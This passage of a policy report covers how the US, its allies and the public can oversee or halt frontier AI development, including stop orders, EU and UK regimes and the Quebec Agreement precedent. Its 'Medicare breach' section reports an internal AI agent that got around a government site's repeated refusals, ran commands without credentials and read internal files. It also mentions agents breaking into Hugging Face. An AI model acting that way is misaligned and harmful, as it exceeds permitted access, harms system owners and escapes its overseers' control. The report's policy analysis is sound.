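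Developers' reports to states would still be useful if a federal agency can halt AI development, because officials in California or New York might have a copy of a warning that the agency ignored or hid for political reasons. The state reports would be less useful if federal officials classified the details, because developers could not then share them with state staff who lacked clearance.

### What members of the public can do

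Published test results let outsiders check whether an agency is treating similar models alike. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders now depend mainly on developers and the British institute for test results.

People can also influence the rules before an agency enforces them. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone, and respond to the important points. Commenters could challenge a threshold that was too high or a definition that covered harmless software. They would not get to comment on an emergency order against one company. Military and foreign affairs functions are exempt from the process, as are most rules under export law.

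The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency has 20 working days to respond, but requests often take months or years. It can withhold classified material. It can also withhold confidential business information, which would include much of what any agency knows about a commercial model.

Lawsuits work better against an order than against a failure to act. A customer can sue over a model it has lost, as Legion Legaltech did. Someone who sues because an agency didn't stop a model will usually fail, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue the environmental regulator when it fails to carry out a specific duty.

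#### Whistleblowers

Company staff may know about a danger months before any regulator does. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

California's SB 53 protects staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover AI workers nationwide and prevent employers from removing that protection by contract. The House sent the bill to its education and workforce committee in May 2025, and by late November 2026 the committee had not met to amend or vote on it.

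Government testers need protection too. An intelligence employee with an urgent concern can take it to an inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside. If the inspector general finds the complaint credible, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, after Justice Department lawyers said the law did not cover it. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, which led to Congress receiving it weeks later.

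#### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 residents over three weekends to discuss AI. An assembly could advise legislators on questions they cannot settle by testing models, such as how much risk of a mistaken shutdown people would accept to prevent a disaster. It would be far too slow to decide whether to stop a model.

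#### If a security agency takes charge

The public would lose some of these routes if a defence, intelligence or nuclear agency made the decisions. In this table, the NSA counts as an intelligence agency, although it is part of the defence department.

| Route | Defence department | Intelligence agency | Energy department's nuclear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Possible if the department chooses | Probably a bare conclusion at most | Possible for some risks, but unlawful for warhead secrets |
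| Comments on rules | Survive for most purchasing rules, but not for military functions | Mostly lost | Survive for ordinary rules |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Survive for many unclassified records | Nearly lost, because a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold details of its activities | Survive for many records, but not for Restricted Data |
| Lawsuits | Survive for companies that the department penalises | Much weaker, because the government can claim that evidence is a state secret | Survive, but with some evidence sealed |
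| Whistleblower protection | Survives for reports to inspectors general and Congress | Survives only through secure official channels | Survives for many contractor staff, but not if they publish secrets |
| Citizens' assemblies | Survive, without secret evidence | Survive, without secret evidence | Survive, without secret evidence |

Congress could restore some public oversight by requiring any of these agencies to publish how many stop orders it issues, the general reason for each and how long each lasts.

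### What the public wants

Polls show strong support for AI regulation, but the answers depend on the question. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities. Eighty percent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had involved another trade-off, such as losing a model they already used.

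In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked 2,000 American adults a question more closely related to stop orders. In the survey, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Most respondents had never used such technology, so their answers are a weak guide to how they would react if an agency switched off a popular chatbot.

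More recent polls show that AI has become an election issue. In an October 2026 survey cited by National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. An NBC News exit poll in November found that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. That question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills and have no opinion on stop orders.

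People can also want regulation without trusting the government to do it well. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, conducted in August 2024 and published the following April, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

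## What allied states can ask for and what they can do themselves

Countries allied to the United States share the risks of models that American companies build, but they cannot order those companies to stop training. British or Australian officials can act on a company's sales, staff and computers in their own country, but not on a training run in Texas. Within one week in June 2026, allies lost access to two models because of an American order, and an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website.

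### The June order seen from abroad

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic made no exception for citizens of allied countries. When the company switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, users abroad lost access too, including any public bodies that had started using Fable. Harvard Law Review describes the order as a secret letter issued without warning.

InfoCom's *Η Anthropic απενεργοποιεί κορυφαία AI μοντέλα μετά από εντολή των ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to work out what the order meant for European users. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on technology that others control. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called access to AI capabilities essential to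 the debate about national security, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*. Neither reaction suggests that Washington had consulted the Commission or Britain.

The immediate economic damage was probably small. The models had been on sale for three days, and the Dutch site IO+ doubted in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) that any European company had built its business around them. IO+ was more worried that, as the order showed, a foreign government could suddenly end an online service.

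Lutnick's second letter also restored access to Mythos only for American organisations, so for four days they could use it to find weaknesses in their software while allied defenders could not. The original letter, read literally, barred Anthropic from giving the models to British government testers without a licence.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government statistics agency, it turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament. The agent found a way to make the server run its commands without an account or password. It read parts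 of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

The harm was minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Defence Minister Richard Marles as saying that the portal held only aggregated figures, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese pointed out that the agent had found a way around the site's repeated refusals.

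OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August while reviewing its agents' past activity. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the Australian government at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the email nine days after it arrived. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

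Australia could not have used a power to stop the agent without knowing about it, so it first needed prompt notice. Some of the delay was Australia's own. OpenAI did not find the breach until August, so a legal reporting deadline could have saved only about four weeks. The report would still have needed to reach an office that was watching for it.

It is unclear whether anyone broke Australian law. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no law, and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University, argued that governments should first enforce their existing laws against unauthorised access to computers. Intent would probably be the difficulty, because those laws were written for people who know they are breaking in, and OpenAI said its models did things the company had not intended.

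On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. It plans mandatory safety standards and a new regulator that can evaluate models and impose "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Developers would have to report incidents by a deadline, and those that did so promptly would get some protection from penalties. Officials are also considering a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The legislation, due in 2027, could let Australia penalise OpenAI for another breach, but an Australian regulator would still have no authority over the company's tests in the United States.

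### What allies control

An ally's most direct power is over its own market. It can ban a company from selling a model there, and the company then has to weigh the lost revenue against the cost of complying. Aviation regulators have a similar power, which China and the EU used to ground the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did. A sales ban gives a country less protection than grounding an aircraft does, though, because an AI agent can reach the country's computers from anywhere. OpenAI was not selling the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so a sales ban would not have kept it out.

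Allies also control the data centres on their soil. They can inspect them, require reports on large training runs and, if their law allows it, order an operator to shut down its machines. These powers help only if the developer trains there, and the company can move its next run elsewhere. The United States also influences which chips arrive. On 16 November it announced that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, but it also means that a data centre in Thailand, an American treaty ally, may need a US licence to expand.

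Chip-making equipment gives a few allies more leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools and chemicals. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of this equipment to China after American pressure. They could in principle also refuse to supply factories that make chips for American developers. But chips already in use would keep working, so a refusal would take years to slow AI development. It would also hurt every industry that needs chips, and the United States could retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts. This leverage is more useful for negotiating a long-term agreement than for responding to a dangerous model.

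Testing is the cheapest of these options and has already produced results. Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies miss. A developer that gives the institute access gets a free expert inspection, and other governments get evidence that does not come from the developer. But the institute needs the developer's cooperation and, as the June letter showed, the US government's permission.

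### Britain and the European Union compared

Britain separates testing from enforcement. The AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests models and advises the rest of the government, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model or keep it off the market. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and helps organisations defend their networks. If the institute found that a model could break into hospital systems, the centre could help hospitals prepare. To keep the model off the market, ministers would have to persuade the developer or find a power in another law.

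The defence ministry contributes expertise through its science laboratory, which has worked with the institute since 2025. The ministry also owns the company that designs Britain's nuclear warheads, so it has the nuclear weapons knowledge that the energy department's laboratories hold in the United States. The British energy ministry deals with the electricity that data centres use and has no comparable role in judging models.

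The EU gave its AI Office, part of the European Commission, much stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

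The AI Office can demand documents and arrange its own evaluation of the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

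But the Act is written for products, and it mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that never offered its model in Europe could train it in the United States without having to deal with the AI Office. Even if an agent like the one in Australia had opened files on a European portal, the developer might not have had to report it. The Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and reading some program files may not qualify.

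Defence ministries are outside the arrangement because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The Act can therefore cover a model that a bank uses but not a version of it that only an army uses. The AI Office has no general right to see what a defence ministry has learned about the model's dangers. Energy ministries have no special role either. France's atomic energy commission designs warheads and runs large supercomputers, much like the American energy department, but the Act gives it no authority over AI models.

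Britain's arrangement is better at discovering a danger, while the EU's is better at compelling a company to act on it. Britain's close ties between testers and intelligence staff help when the evidence is secret, and its institute does not have to regulate the companies whose cooperation it needs. But a developer can ignore the institute's advice. The EU can punish a developer that ignores its demands, provided the company wants European customers.

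### The Quebec Agreement

Britain once had a formal say over American use of the atomic bomb. British scientists had worked on a bomb before the United States began its main effort, but in 1942 and 1943 the Americans cut back the information they shared. On 19 August 1943, in Quebec, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed a secret agreement to restore cooperation. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to a third country without the other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain should get from the work after the war.

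The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, to oversee the joint work and settle disputes. On 4 July 1945 the British representatives told the committee that their government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. The United States had asked for this agreement, although its preparations were by then well advanced and a refusal would have been very difficult.

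The arrangement ended within a year of the war's end. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had signed a note promising full cooperation after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy, which someone had filed among naval papers. President Truman signed another promise of cooperation in November 1945. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then barred the government from sharing most atomic information with any other country, including Britain. Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, reportedly said later that he would have written it differently had he known about the wartime agreement.

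In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent in return for limited technical cooperation. It had already decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Cooperation returned in 1958, when Congress amended the Act and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that still operates. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite the previous autumn, which made the United States more willing to pool its efforts with an ally. The amendment reserved the most sensitive weapons information for allies that had already made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons. Britain, which had by then also tested a hydrogen bomb, was the only ally that qualified.

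The wartime promises proved weak because they rested on two leaders' signatures. Congress had not approved the Quebec Agreement, and most of its members did not know it existed, so they could pass a law that contradicted it without realising. Britain also could not appeal to American voters because the agreement was secret. A ratified treaty would have been stronger, but Congress could still have overridden it in domestic law, since American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty when the two conflict.

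The British institute's agreement to share research and testing with CAISI has the same weakness. It is a memorandum of understanding between two agencies, and a President could tell CAISI to stop cooperating, much as the White House told it to stop publishing. Events in 1958 also suggest that an ally with its own skills gets better terms, so Britain's testers probably give it more reliable influence than any promise from Washington.

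### Proposals for shared oversight

#### Notice of stop orders

Allies could ask for notice before a stop order takes effect. The FRONTIER Act would require reports on stop orders, and Congress could add allied governments to the recipients. Notice would let a foreign hospital or power company switch to another model before losing access to the first. A warning days ahead could leak and would delay an urgent order, so the law might require notice to allies at the moment the company receives the order. The law could also exempt allied testers and cyber defenders from nationality restrictions. These changes would not give allies a veto, but they would address Regnier's complaint about discrimination with little burden on the United States.

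The same law could require American agencies to warn an ally when they learn that a model has attacked the ally's systems. That would not have helped Australia unless OpenAI had first told the US government, so the requirement would work only if developers also had to report incidents to the government.

#### Joint testing

If British and American testers examined the same model and reported separately, each could catch the other's mistakes, and an ally would see the evidence for a stop order before the order arrived. The choice of American agency would affect which allies could take part. The NSA has shared intelligence with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for decades, but not with the AI Office in Brussels. A civilian body such as CAISI could work with both. The energy department has a channel to Britain through the 1958 agreement, which lets American and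 British weapons scientists exchange nuclear secrets. These scientists could probably use it to compare what a model can reveal about warheads, while other allies would receive little more than a conclusion.

#### An allied development partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together, in a partnership between governments and companies. They would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well, and eventually bring the remaining frontier projects into the joint project. They would train the models at a few heavily guarded sites. He argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country, and that access to advanced chips would give allies a reason to join.

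Under this proposal, allied governments would have a vote on whether to start or stop a training run, which no other proposal offers. Cost is another argument for it. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest run possible by 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which is more than most allies could afford alone.

But American companies already lead and have little reason to hand their work to a committee of governments. The partnership would also leave the weights and most of the computers in the United States unless its founders agreed otherwise. A later Congress could exclude the allies, as Congress did in 1946. Spreading the computers and weights among member countries would make that harder, though each extra site would be another place to steal the weights from.

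#### An inspection agency

Belfield's other main proposal is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would grow out of the existing network of national testing institutes. Members would agree on common safeguards, and the agency would then check that members were following them, eventually by inspecting data centres. In one technique, inspectors would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspectors would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the work it was doing.

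A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. That would give the plan some force, but mainly against countries that import chips, because the United States designs the leading chips and would be hard to cut off. If an agency reported that an American developer had broken the rules, the US government would still decide whether to act.

Belfield also proposes that the agency promote AI research and share its benefits, which could create the same conflict of aims that damaged the American Atomic Energy Commission. He accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to build. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so his administration is unlikely to start building them.

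### The US–China dialogue

The United States has meanwhile opened talks with China, its main rival. During Trump's visit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

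The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power network by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction for such cases. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether the text defines an incident and who will answer at each end.

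Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is a broader and vaguer aim. An unwritten understanding is an even weaker commitment than the Quebec Agreement, which had a text and a committee.

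Neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its developers or object to a training run. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. American allies are not part of the dialogue. They could ask Washington for their own incident channel, with named officials on duty at both ends, so that the next warning does not go to a public inbox.
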